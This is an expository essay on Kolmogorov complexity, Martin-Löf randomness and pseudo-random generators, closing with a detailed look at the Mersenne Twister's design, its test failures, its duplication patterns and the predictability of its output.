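# Kolmogorov complexity and pseudo-random numbers: how deterministic sequences can model chance

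## Chance, randomness and the length of the shortest description

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the string and then stops. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. It gives a definition of randomness that applies to a single string, however the string was produced: a string is random if no program much shorter than the string itself can print it. A pseudo-random number generator is a deterministic program that expands a short starting value, the seed, into a long sequence that looks like the record of a chance process. By Kolmogorov's standard such sequences are far from random, since a short program and a short seed reproduce every bit. Simulations, algorithms and ciphers nevertheless use them in place of chance, usually with success. Why this works, and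 where it fails, depends on what "random" means.

### A thousand tails

If a fair coin is tossed 1,000 times, there are 2^1000 possible records, each with probability 2^−1000. A record of 1,000 tails is as likely as any other, yet anyone who saw it would stop believing that the coin was fair. Its tiny probability cannot be the reason, because every other record has the same probability and would discredit the coin too. *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability* (Shen, 2009) also illustrates the puzzle with a casino that buys shuffled decks of cards from a factory. The factory's quality control department approves some decks and blocks others as badly shuffled. All orders of the cards are equally probable, so it is hard to see what the department could be checking.

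Shen answers that statisticians reject a hypothesis when an event is both improbable under that hypothesis and simple to describe. If a fair coin is tossed 1000 times, the outcome "all tails" has probability 2^−1000 and takes two words to describe, so observing it is grounds for rejecting the hypothesis that the coin is fair. "The first toss is a tail" is about as simple, but its probability is 1/2, so it is not evidence against fairness. A typical sequence of heads and tails is as improbable as all tails, but it can only be described by listing every toss, so it is not evidence against fairness either.

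Shen thinks that a simple, very improbable pattern should lead us to reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair, even if nobody had the pattern in mind before the tosses. His reason is that all the simple and very improbable events together are improbable too. Suppose that a record seems patternless until somebody notices that every third toss alternates between heads and tails. At eight bits per character, there are 2^240 texts of thirty characters, so thirty characters can describe at most 2^240 events. If we keep only the events with probability below 2^−300, the chance that any of them happens is below 2^−60, or about one in a billion billion. A statistician could have announced this whole collection before the first toss, and it would have included the alternating pattern, which has probability 2^−332.

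The rule has to measure simplicity relative to everything known before the experiment, as Shen does. If a record of 1,000 tosses exactly repeats last week's record, nobody will believe it came from a fair coin, even if last week's record had no pattern. The new record is simple given the old one, though not on its own. This relative measure, called conditional complexity, matters a good deal for pseudo-random generators because somebody or something always holds the seed.

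### The shortest program

A string x is simple if its Kolmogorov complexity K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and halts, is small. A string of a million zeros has a very small K because a one-line loop prints it. For a string with no regularity, the best program contains the string and copies it out. Such a program exists for every string, so K(x) is never more than the length of x plus a constant.

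The obvious worry is that program length depends on the programming language. The invariance theorem, which Solomonoff and Kolmogorov each proved, limits the damage. Take a universal language U, one in which a programmer can write an interpreter for any other language A. A program in A becomes a program in U once the interpreter stands in front of it. Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, marks the point where the interpreter ends by putting a 0 after each of its bits except the last, which gets a 1. An interpreter of a bits then costs 2a bits, and for every string x

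K_U(x) ≤ K_A(x) + 2a.

The extra length does not depend on x, so switching between two universal languages changes the complexity of any string by at most a fixed number of bits. The choice of language hardly matters for strings of many millions of bits, but it matters so much for a string of twenty bits that K(x) means almost nothing. Gács points out that any given string has complexity zero in some universal language.

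Most strings are complex, which *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) proves in one line by counting. A string of n bits can be shortened by more than c bits only if it has a program shorter than n − c bits. There is one program of length 0, there are two of length 1, four of length 2, and so on up to length n − c − 1, which makes at most 2^(n−c) − 1 programs. Each program prints at most one string. Since there are 2^n strings of length n, fewer than one in 2^c can be shortened by more than c bits. So fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits, and fewer than one in a million by more than twenty, whatever the string length or compression method.

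In this section, a finite string is random if it is incompressible, meaning that its complexity is about as large as its length. Randomness in this sense is a matter of degree, which avoids a problem with sharper definitions that Stipčević (2023) describes in *Randomness*. The computer scientist Donald Knuth once proposed a definition for finite strings under which certain 11-bit strings, such as 01010101010, do not count as random. A long sequence built only from approved 11-bit blocks never contains the excluded strings as blocks, whereas a real coin produces each of them about once in 2,048 blocks. Kolmogorov's measure excludes no strings and instead assigns each one a shortfall, the number of bits by which K(x) falls below the string's length. Large shortfalls are rare.

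Counting also explains a regularity that anyone can check. Shen proposes tossing a coin a million times, storing the results as a file and compressing it with gzip. The file will never shrink by more than 1 per cent, because fewer than one file in 2^10000 can shrink that far. Shen thinks this deserves to be called a law of nature.

K allows a neater reply to the charge of hindsight. Gács tells a story, due to Leonid Levin, about a ruling party that wins thirty elections in a row with over 99 per cent of the vote. In every even-numbered election, the third decimal of its share is the corresponding digit of π. A government that insists the elections were fair ought to accept any bet at fair odds, and a bet on this pattern would have paid 10^15 to one, but nobody would have thought of placing it. For n tosses of a fair coin, however, a single bet covers every such case. The bettor stakes one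 dollar and receives 2^(n−K(x)) dollars when the record is x. The average payoff is at most one dollar (for a variant of K that comes up below), so the odds are fair. Yet the bettor collects a fortune whenever the record has a short description of any kind, including kinds that nobody had considered. A version of this bet for decimal digits would have ruined the government, even if nobody had thought of π.

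### What nobody can compute or prove

There is a catch in settling that bet. No program computes K. The proof adapts Berry's paradox, which concerns "the least number that cannot be defined in less than 100 words", a phrase that defines the number in far fewer. Suppose that some program did compute K(x) for every x. Then a programmer could wrap it in a loop that goes through all strings in order of length, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. Say that the routine and the loop take 10,000 bits. The number one million takes another 20. The whole program is then a little over 10,000 bits long, and it prints a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. That is a contradiction, and a larger routine only calls for a larger number in place of the million, since writing down a number m takes only about log m bits. (Logarithms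 here are to base 2.)

K can still be approximated from above. A computer can, in principle, find K^t(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps, by running every sufficiently short program for t steps. As t grows, K^t(x) falls until it reaches K(x), but there is no general way to tell when it has done so, because a shorter program may still be running and we cannot always determine whether it will halt. A short program for a string therefore proves that the string is compressible, but failing to find one does not prove that it is incompressible.

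Mathematical proof does not fill the gap either. By Chaitin's theorem, any formal theory that proves only true statements about complexity has a fixed bound, and it cannot prove that any string's complexity exceeds that bound. The argument is again Berry's. A program can list all the proofs in the theory, stop at the first one that ends in "K(x) > m" for a chosen large m, and print that x. The program needs only the axioms, the number m and a few instructions. If m is much larger than the program's length, x has a description shorter than m bits, so the theorem is false. Gács proves a version in which the bound is about p + 2 log p bits, plus a constant, where p is the length in bits of a program that lists the axioms.

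Nearly all strings of a billion bits are incompressible, but no one can prove from ordinary axioms that any particular one is, even if it came from tossing real coins. The claim that a record is random therefore remains a hypothesis, which someone could refute by finding a shorter program that produces the record.

### Infinite sequences, betting systems and tests

Infinite sequences can be divided sharply into random and non-random ones, though it took almost fifty years to find out how. Richard von Mises began in 1919 from the observation that betting systems fail. He called a sequence of 0s and 1s random if the long-run frequency of 1s exists and is the same in every subsequence that a gambler might pick out. The gambler may use the place numbers and earlier results, but not the result being bet on. The alternating sequence 010101… has the same frequency of 1s as a fair coin, but it is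 not random by this definition because a gambler who bets on 1 at every even place always wins.

If any function counts as a selection rule, then for every sequence some rule picks out exactly the 1s, and no sequence qualifies as random. In 1940 Alonzo Church admitted only rules that an algorithm can compute, arguing that a betting system is no use to a player who cannot work it out. Almost all sequences then qualify, but these include some that should not. Jean Ville had already shown in 1939 that for any countable list of selection rules, there is a sequence that satisfies them all and yet, at every point, has had at least as many 1s as 0s. *Chance versus Randomness*, Antony Eagle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the frequency of 1s in such a sequence has the right limit but always approaches it from above. A gambler who bets on 1 every time is therefore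 never behind, which is not how a fair coin behaves.

In 1966 Per Martin-Löf defined random sequences by requiring every property of chance sequences that a program can check, instead of adding requirements one at a time. A test is a program that lists, for each level n, a set V_n of initial segments such that a sequence of fair tosses begins with one of them with probability at most 2^−n. A sequence fails the test if, for every n, it begins with a segment in V_n. In a test for "a 1 at every seventh place", for instance, V_n contains the segments that have a 1 at each of the first n of those places. A sequence that fails no test is Martin-Löf random. Martin-Löf proved that there is a universal test, such that any sequence that passes it passes all the others, and that almost every sequence passes it. *Irreversibility and randomness* (2025) notes that a large part of the difficulty had always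 been to say what a "pattern" is. In Martin-Löf's definition, a pattern is anything that some program can use to build such a test.

Von Mises wanted to define randomness first and then define probabilities as frequencies in random sequences. A Martin-Löf test uses probabilities from the start, since it requires V_n to be small, and the sequences that pass for a fair coin are different from those that pass for a biased one. In *Typical = random*, Landsman (2023) concludes that von Mises's order has to be reversed, because randomness is always relative to some probability measure. That seems right. All discussion of fair tosses in this report assumes the uniform measure.

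No computable sequence is Martin-Löf random. Let s be a sequence that some program prints, and let V_n contain a single segment, the first n bits of s. Fair tosses begin with that segment with probability 2^−n, and the program that prints s can be used to list the segments. The sets V_n therefore form a Martin-Löf test, and s fails it. The same argument applies to the digits of π and to any generator that runs forever from a fixed seed.

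Levin and Claus-Peter Schnorr independently proved a theorem that connects tests with short descriptions. Defining a random infinite sequence as one whose initial segments are all incompressible, up to some constant, requires a different version of K. With K as defined so far, *Key developments in algorithmic randomness* (2020) recalls, no sequence qualifies. To see why, read the first k bits of a sequence as a number m, and use the next m bits as a program. A machine can recover the first k bits from the program's length, so the segment of k + m bits has a program about k bits shorter than itself, and k can be as large as one likes. The solution is to allow only programs that mark their own end, so that no valid program is the beginning of another, as with telephone numbers. The length of a program then gives the machine no extra information. With this prefix-free complexity, which also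 makes the odds fair in the bet above, the Martin-Löf random sequences are exactly those whose first n bits have complexity at least n − c for every n, where c is a constant that may differ from one sequence to another. For finite strings the two versions of K differ only by a logarithmic term, which most of what follows can ignore.

### A bound for every generator

Nobody runs a generator for ever, so the finite version of these results is the useful one. Take a generator whose code is g bits long, give it a seed of k bits, and let it produce N bits of output. Here is a program that prints exactly that output: the code, then the seed, then the number N in binary, with a few markers to separate the parts and an instruction to stop after N bits. Writing N takes about log N bits. Therefore

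K(first N output bits) ≤ k + g + O(log N),

where O(log N) stands for a term that grows no faster than a fixed multiple of log N. The right-hand side barely moves as N grows. Once the output is much longer than seed and code together, nearly all of it is redundant.

Shen's example has a seed of 1,000 bits and an output of 10^10 bits. If the code takes 10,000 bits and the number N takes 34, the output has a description of roughly 11,000 bits, about a millionth of its length. By the counting argument, fewer than one in 2^9,999,900,000 strings of that length compress so well. Counting the seeds also shows that the outputs are rare, since 2^1000 seeds can produce at most 2^1000 of the 2^(10^10) strings of that length.

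If f is any computable transformation, K(f(x)) exceeds K(x) by at most about the length of a program for f. Feeding the output into a second generator, or scrambling it in some elaborate way, therefore raises the bound only by the length of the new code.

"This string is an output of the generator for some seed" is a simple event if the generator's code is short. For fair coin tosses, its probability is at most 2^1000 divided by 2^(10^10). By Shen's rule, the output of any generator is therefore much stronger evidence against a fair coin than a thousand tails. With the seed, checking that a string came from the generator takes no longer than running it. Without the seed, the obvious method is to try 2^1000 seeds, which is infeasible. Ordinary compression programs usually cannot shorten the output, and for some generators, if a widely held assumption about hard computations is correct, no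 fast test can tell the output from coin tosses. K ignores how long a program takes to run and how hard it is to find, but nearly all uses of generators depend on these computational limits.

### Chance in the process, randomness in the product

Eagle argues in *Probability and Randomness* that chance and randomness are different things, although ordinary speech uses "by chance" and "random" more or less interchangeably. Chance is objective probability, a property of a process. A fair coin toss, for example, has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, whether the coin is tossed once or a million times. Randomness, as the preceding pages use the term, is a property of the sequence of results, however it was produced. Each can occur without the other, but they are easy to confuse because repeated fair tosses typically produce a random sequence.

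The Stanford Encyclopedia entry uses a pseudo-random generator as an example of chance without randomness. Many simple programs take their seed from the computer's clock. If the moment when somebody starts the program is a matter of chance, then so is the sequence it produces, since starting it a moment later would have produced a different one. The sequence is still compressible, by the bound just given. A programmer who typed in the same seed on purpose would have got the same bits with no chance involved, so the bits alone can't show whether a sequence was produced by chance.

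The baker's transformation is the standard example of randomness without chance. It stretches a square with sides of length 1 to twice its width and half its height, cuts it down the middle, and stacks the right half on top of the left. Suppose we follow one point as the transformation is repeated and, before each stretch, write 0 if the point is in the left half of the square and 1 if it is in the right half. The rule is deterministic, yet for almost every starting point the resulting sequence is Martin-Löf random, because it consists of the binary digits of the point's initial horizontal coordinate, and almost all numbers have random digits. Some philosophers would reply that chance can exist even under deterministic laws, or that the starting point itself came about by chance, in which case the only chance event was at the beginning.

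The bound that holds for generators also applies to the baker's transformation, which likewise expands a starting value by a fixed rule. Its starting value is a real number with infinitely many digits. The first N bits of the record are the first N digits of that number, so they are equally complex, and all the randomness in the record comes from the starting value. A generator has the same kind of dynamics, but its starting value has finite length because a computer can store only finitely many digits.

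The one link Eagle allows between product and process is that a patternless sequence is good evidence that a chance process produced it, just as a thousand tails in a row is good evidence against a fair coin. Pseudo-random generators weaken even this link, because a good one produces sequences that look exactly like the product of chance to anyone who can run only finitely many tests. Eagle recommends that inquirers mostly set aside the randomness of the data and ask directly how likely it is that a chance process was at work, adding in a footnote that the physical characteristics of the process are usually the better guide. This is sound advice for anyone given bits from an unknown source. Stipčević, who builds random number devices out of photons and mirrors, goes further and defines randomness by the process alone. On this definition, a device is random if each bit it produces is as likely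 to be 1 as 0 and carries no information about the bits before it. That is a reasonable specification for hardware, but it doesn't explain how a program that fails it completely can be useful.

### What standing in for chance can mean

A pseudo-random number generator cannot supply chance, or randomness in Kolmogorov's sense. A user might need chance for at least four different purposes, and what the generator can supply depends on the purpose.

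The least demanding requirement is that a sequence have the right averages. Polls and simulations often need only an estimate close to the true value, and any representative sample will give one. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a hypothetical survey of incomes that selects everybody whose minute of birth ends in 7. The selection follows an obvious rule and involves no chance, but if birth minutes are unrelated to income, the sample will still give a good estimate of the average. Even 010101… has the right average if only the frequency of 1s matters.

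Other uses require a sequence with no detectable pattern, and whether a generator's output qualifies depends on which tests are allowed. Martin-Löf's tests include every test that a program can carry out, with no limit on time, and every generator fails one of them. A user with an ordinary computer needs only a generator that passes all fast tests. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of quicksort, a sorting method that relies on random choices for its speed. If quicksort ran noticeably slower with a generator's numbers than with truly random ones, timing it would be a fast test that told the two apart, so a generator that passes all fast tests cannot slow quicksort down by much. Passing a particular collection of tests guarantees far less. Stipčević reports a wide consensus that it shows only that a sequence is good enough for uses in which the tested properties are the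 ones that matter.

Unpredictability is a separate property, because it depends on what the predictor knows. In 1955 the RAND Corporation published a large table of random digits, which show no order or pattern. But they are useless for a secret key, since anyone who has the book and knows the page can read off the next digit. K of a long stretch of the table is high, but K of the same stretch given the book is close to zero. Likewise, K of a generator's output given its seed is close to zero. A lottery or a cipher needs numbers that an opponent cannot guess, so a generator with a guessable seed is worthless for either, even if its statistics are excellent.

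Finally, a user may need the numbers to be independent of everything else in the model. The birth-minute survey goes wrong if hospitals in rich districts round their records to the nearest five minutes, because selecting people by the digit 7 is then correlated with the quantity under study. Generators can fail in the same way. If two supposedly separate runs of a simulation start from the same seed, each may look fine on its own, but the second contains no new information, like the coin that repeated last week's tosses. Gács measures the overlap between two strings as K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y), where K(x, y) is the complexity of the pair. This is close to zero for independent tosses and close to K(x) for a string and its copy. No test of a single sequence can measure this overlap, because it depends on how the numbers relate to what they are used on.

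## The Mersenne Twister: billions of numbers from a few thousand bytes

Programs in Python, R or Matlab usually get their random numbers from the Mersenne Twister, a generator that Makoto Matsumoto and Takuji Nishimura introduced in *Mersenne Twister* (1998). *Random Numbers in Scientific Computing* (2010) also lists it in the C++ library Boost and the GNU Scientific Library. The standard version, MT19937, produces 32-bit numbers for simulations. Its inventors knew Kolmogorov's definition of randomness but did not use it. In *Pseudorandom Number Generation*, Matsumoto, Saito and colleagues (2006) call it "too restrictive for efficient random number generation". This objection is fair because no program with a short seed can satisfy the definition. The inventors aimed instead for two properties they could prove, a very long period and an even distribution of the output. They admit that no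 rigorous argument connects either property with randomness.

### How the generator works

The generator keeps 624 words of 32 bits each in memory. If x_0, x_1, x_2 and so on are the words in order of production, each new word comes from three old ones:

x_{k+624} = x_{k+397} ⊕ (top bit of x_k, then low 31 bits of x_{k+1}) A

The sign ⊕ stands for XOR, which compares two words bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. The bracket is a 32-bit word made from parts of two neighbouring words. A is a 32 × 32 matrix of 0s and 1s. Matsumoto and Nishimura chose it so that multiplying by it takes only a shift and at most one XOR, which avoids the usual slowness of matrix multiplication. The program shifts the word one place to the right and, if the bit that drops off the end is a 1, XORs the result with the constant 9908B0DF (in hexadecimal). Without A, each bit of a word would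 depend mainly on the bits in the same position in earlier words. Multiplying by A, the "twist", mixes the positions.

The generator tempers each word before outputting it, which spreads the output more evenly and does not affect the stored words. Tempering XORs the word with a copy of itself shifted 11 places to the right, then with copies shifted 7 and 15 places to the left, and finally with a copy shifted 18 places to the right. For the two left shifts, a mask first blanks out some of the copy's bits. Trinity College Dublin's *The Mersenne Twister* gives all the constants and a complete 49-line Python program.

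The 624 words also need starting values. In the usual scheme the user supplies a 32-bit seed, which becomes x_0, and a formula produces each later word from the one before:

x_i = 1812433253 · (x_{i−1} ⊕ (x_{i−1} shifted right by 30 places)) + i,

keeping only the last 32 bits. The program runs this formula once, at the start. Everything after that is linear in arithmetic modulo 2, which means that each bit of each output is the XOR of some fixed selection of bits in the starting state. Most of what is good and bad about the Mersenne Twister follows from this linearity.

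The recurrence uses only the top bit of x_k, so 31 of the 19,968 stored bits are unused and the effective state has 19,937 bits. Matsumoto and Nishimura chose this size because 2^19937 − 1 is a Mersenne prime. Each step multiplies the state, written as a column of bits, by one fixed matrix. If the characteristic polynomial of that matrix does not factor, the number of steps before a nonzero state recurs must divide 2^19937 − 1. A prime's only divisors are 1 and itself, and the count can't be 1 because the state changes from one step to the next. All states except the all-zero one therefore lie on a single cycle, and the sequence repeats only after 2^19937 − 1 numbers, or about 10^6001. If 2^19937 − 1 were composite, the designers would have had to factor it to establish the period, which Matsumoto and colleagues describe as often difficult for numbers beyond about 2,000 bits.

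Users liked the long period, although it is far longer than anyone needs. A computer generating a billion numbers a second since the Big Bang would have produced fewer than 2^89 numbers. In *It Is High Time We Let Go Of The Mersenne Twister*, Vigna (2019) calls 19,937 bits "ridiculously too much" and argues that a state of 256 bits would be ample, even when many processors start from random seeds.

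### Equidistribution

Over one full period, every possible block of 623 consecutive outputs occurs exactly twice, except the block of all zeros, which occurs once. The title of the 1998 paper calls the generator "623-dimensionally equidistributed" for this reason. There are 2^19937 states and 2^(623 × 32) = 2^19936 blocks. The map from states to blocks is linear, and linear algebra shows that it reaches every block, so each block comes from exactly two states. One of the two states that lead to the all-zero block is the all-zero state, which is not on the cycle.

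A uniformly random starting state therefore gives the next 623 outputs exactly the same distribution as 623 truly random words, so no test can tell the two apart better than by guessing. Few other generators have such a guarantee, but it covers only about two and a half kilobytes of output and requires a random state of 19,937 bits, which a 32-bit seed does not supply. For longer runs, Matsumoto and colleagues appeal to experience. For example, a simulated random walk that uses one random bit per step usually shows no deviation if the number of steps does not exceed the dimension of equidistribution.

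Vigna thinks equidistribution "looks nice" but has little other value. It describes the whole period, and any user sees only a negligible part of that. He takes a related generator, WELL1024a, which has a perfect equidistribution score, and flips the top bit of one output out of almost 2^1024. The score drops from the best possible to the worst, yet nobody could ever notice the change. He also points out that perfectly equidistributed linear generators fail tests for linearity just as other linear generators do. This seems to show that equidistribution is not evidence about long runs, though its guarantee for short ones still holds.

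### A billion numbers in four kilobytes

If the generator starts from a random state, its first 623 outputs are uniformly random, so the Kolmogorov complexity of the first N outputs almost certainly grows by about 32 bits per number up to that point, as it would for coin tosses. The next number adds only one bit. Its other 31 bits follow from the numbers already known, because the only unknown input to the recurrence is the top bit of a single earlier word. After that, the complexity stops growing, apart from the few bits needed to write down N.

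A billion 32-bit outputs contain 3.2 × 10^10 bits. The Dublin program has about 1,300 characters, or a little over 10,000 bits at eight bits each. To describe the billion outputs, we need the program, 19,937 bits of state and 30 bits for the number one billion. The total is roughly 30,000 bits, or just under four kilobytes, about a millionth of the length of the output. The usual seeding replaces the 19,937 bits of state with a 32-bit seed, which shortens the description to about 10,500 bits, nearly all of it program.

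Yet gzip cannot shorten the file. It saves space by replacing repeated strings with pointers to earlier occurrences and by giving common bytes shorter codes. In the Mersenne Twister's output, all bytes are about equally common, and strings repeat about as often as they would by chance. The recurrence computes each word from words at most 624 places earlier, or about 2,500 bytes, well within the 32,768 bytes that gzip searches. But it is an XOR relation between scattered bits, which a search for repeated strings does not detect. A compressor written for this one generator could check that the numbers obey the recurrence and store only the first 624.

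### Shuffles that cannot happen

The bound limits how many ways a program can shuffle cards. A deck of 52 cards has 52! orderings, about 8 × 10^67 or 2^226. A program that seeds the Mersenne Twister with 32 bits and then shuffles can produce at most 2^32 of them, about one in 2 × 10^58. Suppose an online card room reseeds before every deal and a player knows the program. The player can try all 4.3 billion seeds in hours on an ordinary computer and keep those that match the visible cards. Once seven cards in known positions are visible, the chance that any wrong seed still matches is below one in a hundred, so the player almost certainly knows the other 45.

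Small seeds also cause problems in simulations. Matsumoto and colleagues warn that after some tens of thousands of runs with random 32-bit seeds, there is about an even chance that two share a seed and are therefore identical. Since 2002 the inventors' starting routine has accepted seeds of any length, so the limit is now the size of the state rather than the size of the seed.

Python's documentation, as quoted in the forum thread *Why is there mention of permutations in random.shuffle() docs?*, warns that shuffling a long list can never produce most of its orderings. It adds that a list of 2,080 items "is the largest that can fit within the period" of the Mersenne Twister. A list of 2,081 items has nearly a hundred times 2^19937 orderings, and each starting state leads to only one, so about 99 per cent of the orderings are out of reach. The warning is older than Python's use of the Mersenne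 Twister. Peters (2013), one of the language's developers, recalls that the previous generator could not produce all the orderings of a single deck of cards.

Counting shows only that there are enough states for every ordering of a list of up to 2,080 items, not that every ordering is reachable. Equidistribution proves that every ordering is reachable for lists of up to 623 items, provided that the shuffle uses one output per draw, because every sequence of 623 outputs occurs somewhere in the period. *a note in random.shuffle.__doc__* (Ewing, 2006) quotes a message in which Peters concluded that he could leave out a warning "until the casinos switch to 12-deck blackjack", which would use 624 cards. Ewing asked in reply whether some starting states might have much shorter periods, but the single cycle rules that out.

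### A complexity that computers can measure

Matsumoto and colleagues recall that when Matsumoto described the generator to Donald Knuth in 1996, Knuth found it interesting "but not well-tested". The generator passed diehard, the standard collection of tests at the time. L'Ecuyer and Simard (2007) presented a much larger collection in *TestU01*, a software library that applies statistical tests to generators. According to Florida State University's lecture slides, also titled *TestU01*, the library contains more than 160 tests, and the Mersenne Twister fails several in BigCrush, one of its test batteries.

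The tests that the Mersenne Twister is certain to fail are those of linear complexity. The linear complexity of a sequence of bits is the smallest L for which each bit after the first L is the XOR of a fixed selection from the L bits before it. It resembles Kolmogorov complexity, but with linear recurrences in place of programs. Recurrences are much less expressive than programs, which makes the shortest one computable. The Berlekamp–Massey algorithm finds it by reading the sequence one bit at a time and keeping the shortest recurrence that fits so far. When the recurrence predicts the next bit wrongly, the algorithm corrects it, making it longer if necessary. For n coin tosses, the linear complexity is close to n/2, because a recurrence of length L is specified by 2L bits, L for the selection and L for the starting values, so matching n arbitrary bits takes a length of about n/2.

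The top bits of successive Mersenne Twister outputs, like the bits in any other position, obey a recurrence of length 19,937 because the generator's state changes by a fixed linear map. The algorithm would return a number very close to 50,000 for 100,000 coin tosses, but it returns 19,937 for 100,000 top bits and would return the same number for a million. According to PCG's *Empirical Statistical Tests*, a page on the website of a rival family of generators, the linear-complexity test in TestU01 takes only a couple of seconds.

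A second test for linearity fills a square matrix with output bits and computes its rank in arithmetic modulo 2. Random matrices nearly always have full rank or fall one or two short. The rank of a matrix of Mersenne Twister bits cannot be much larger than the number of bits in the generator's state, so the test detects the linearity only if the matrix has more than about 20,000 rows. Generators of the same family with smaller states fail with smaller matrices.

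In 2006 the inventors and their colleagues wrote that their generator passed all the tests in diehard and TestU01. Schumacher, Nishimura and Matsumoto (2025), in *Some Patterns of Duplications in the outputs of Mersenne Twister Pseudorandom Number Generator MT19937*, concede the failure on linear complexity but think it should not matter for most applications, because the test only checks whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even. Few simulations depend on that. Pierre L'Ecuyer, co-author of TestU01, and François Panneton had argued similarly, in a passage Vigna quotes, that programs usually turn the raw bits into real numbers and then apply a nonlinear function, which generally removes the linear relations.

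Vigna replies with a counterexample. A mathematician studying random matrices fills a thousand 1024 × 1024 matrices with random 0s and 1s, computes the characteristic polynomial of each in ordinary integer arithmetic, and counts the odd coefficients, expecting about 512. Vigna found an average of 512.9 with bits from the cipher AES, but 319.4 with a small member of the Mersenne Twister family, which has 607 bits of state. The matrices from the small generator had low rank modulo 2, which made many of the coefficients even. He then repeated the experiment with real numbers between 0 and 1, writing a 1 for each number above one half and a 0 for each below, and again with matrix entries of 2, 5 and 6 in unequal proportions. The count was still distorted in both cases. The generator's linear relations can therefore affect the result of a nonlinear computation, and the mathematician might have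 mistaken the effect for a property of random matrices.

The experiment does not show the same error in MT19937, because doing so would require matrices about twenty times as wide. Vigna responds that a large state only hides the defect and is a poor way to avoid failing tests, since it takes up processor memory that a better design would not need.

Vigna is more hesitant about whether the tests are fair. A statistical test can use so much knowledge of a generator that it becomes an attack. For example, a generator built from AES would badly fail a test that decrypts its output, but only someone with the secret key can run that test. He thinks the tests for linearity come close to being attacks. They still seem acceptable, because the Berlekamp–Massey algorithm needs neither the seed nor the generator's constants, and anyone can run it on bits of unknown origin.

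### Outputs 396 and 623 places apart

The 31 idle bits cause another weakness in the recurrence. With i = k + 1, the word x_{i+623} is the XOR of x_{i+396} and a twisted word made from the low 31 bits of x_i and one bit of x_{i−1}. Anyone who knows the outputs at places i and i + 396 therefore has only two candidates for the output at place i + 623, compared with more than four billion for truly random numbers.

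Harase (2013), in *On the F2-linear relations of Mersenne Twister pseudorandom number generators*, worked out the relations within such triples explicitly. In one relation, the XOR of six bits, two from each output, is always zero. Coin tosses would satisfy this relation half the time, so forty triples are enough to distinguish the generator from chance with near certainty.

Harase also showed that a standard test detects the problem when applied to the right outputs. The birthday-spacings test treats each triple as a point in a cube. It divides the cube into 2^63 small numbered boxes, places 20 million points in them, lists the numbers of the occupied boxes in order, and counts the repeated gaps between neighbours on the list. Random points would give about 217 repeats. Harase added up the counts from five rounds for each of five starting states, and every p-value (the probability that true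 randomness would give a result at least as extreme) was below 10^−15. Each test took about eight minutes on a desktop computer.

Both sides of the argument play this result down. Schumacher and colleagues call the test "rather artificial" because it looks only at outputs in selected positions, and Vigna, who wants to retire the generator, agrees that it uses too much inside knowledge. Harase stresses that the bad positions are not easy to find with the traditional measures of quality. These positions would still matter to a simulation that happened to use outputs 0, 396 and 623 of every batch for related purposes. That is unlikely, but a user has no convenient way to rule it out.

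### Repetitions that bring others with them

The most recent finding began with a test that does not use the recurrence. Alain Schumacher ran MT19937 until some 32-bit value appeared for the second time, recorded how many outputs that took, and started the next search from there. He did this 100 billion times. The birthday problem implies that a search takes about 82,000 outputs on average, so the experiment used around 8 × 10^15 numbers. Schumacher counted how often each length occurred, whereas an earlier version of the test had only compared average lengths over 100 searches.

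By chance, a search of length 623 would occur about 14,500 times in 100 billion, but the Mersenne Twister produced more than 40 times as many. The counts for lengths 622 and 624 were not unusual, but there were similar peaks at 1,246 and 2,492. Nishimura and Matsumoto then explained the peaks.

Suppose that the outputs at places i + 396 and i + 623 are equal. This happens with probability 2^−32, as it should. By the recurrence,

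x_{i+1246} ⊕ x_{i+792} = T_{i+623} ⊕ T_{i+396}.

The twisted words on the right contain the low 31 bits of x_{i+623} and x_{i+396}, which are the same by assumption. The only other input to each is the top bit of the preceding word. If these two top bits agree, which happens with probability 1/2, the right-hand side is zero and the outputs at places i + 792 and i + 1246 are also equal. Tempering does not affect this, because it maps words one-to-one. For truly random numbers, the second coincidence would have probability 2^−32 whether or not the first had occurred. A search that ends with the first repetition, at place i + 623, is therefore often followed by one that ends at place i + 1246, 623 outputs later.

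Schumacher and colleagues' theorem extends the chain. Doubling the distances again gives another coincidence, which follows the second with probability 1/4, and the next three follow with probabilities 1/16, 1/256 and 1/65,536. The pattern arises because 19,937 = 623 × 32 + 1, so only one bit of the oldest word enters the recurrence, and the matrix that carries it contains a single 1. In the 64-bit version of the generator, 33 bits enter, and the pattern does not appear.

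Schumacher and colleagues do not consider this a serious defect, because finding it takes "astronomical efforts". That is true for someone who does not know what to look for. But a programmer who knows the theorem can wait for two equal outputs 227 places apart, which turn up about once in four billion numbers, and check whether the predicted second pair follows. A few tens of billions of numbers, which take minutes to generate and check, would expose the generator. Still, Schumacher and colleagues are probably right that the defect is not serious in practice, because it could disturb only a simulation that depended on exact repetitions of 32-bit values at particular distances.

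Vigna recommends dropping the Mersenne Twister as a general-purpose generator, and his argument doesn't depend on its defects being serious. He lists alternatives, some of which he designed with David Blackman, that are faster, need far less memory and fail no known statistical test. If he is right about them, new software has no reason to accept even a small risk. There is still a reason to keep the Mersenne Twister in existing software, because changing the generator changes every result that depends on a recorded seed.

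### How 624 outputs give away the rest

Tempering can be reversed, so it hides no information. Its last step XORs the word with a copy of itself shifted 18 places to the right. This leaves the top 18 bits unchanged, so repeating the step restores the other 14. The three earlier steps can be undone in the same way, though some take several rounds. Cook (2026), in *Reverse engineering Mersenne Twister with Linear Algebra*, reverses all four steps at once by writing tempering as a 32 × 32 matrix of 0s and 1s and computing its inverse.

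An observer who undoes the tempering on 624 consecutive outputs recovers 624 consecutive words of the recurrence, which determine every later word. The Dublin page includes a short program that copies a running generator in this way and then matches it number for number. Even if a program reveals only the top bit of each number, which shows whether the number is above or below the midpoint of the range, an observer can still predict the sequence. The Berlekamp–Massey algorithm, which is also used to test generators, finds the recurrence behind those bits after about 40,000 of them and predicts all the rest.

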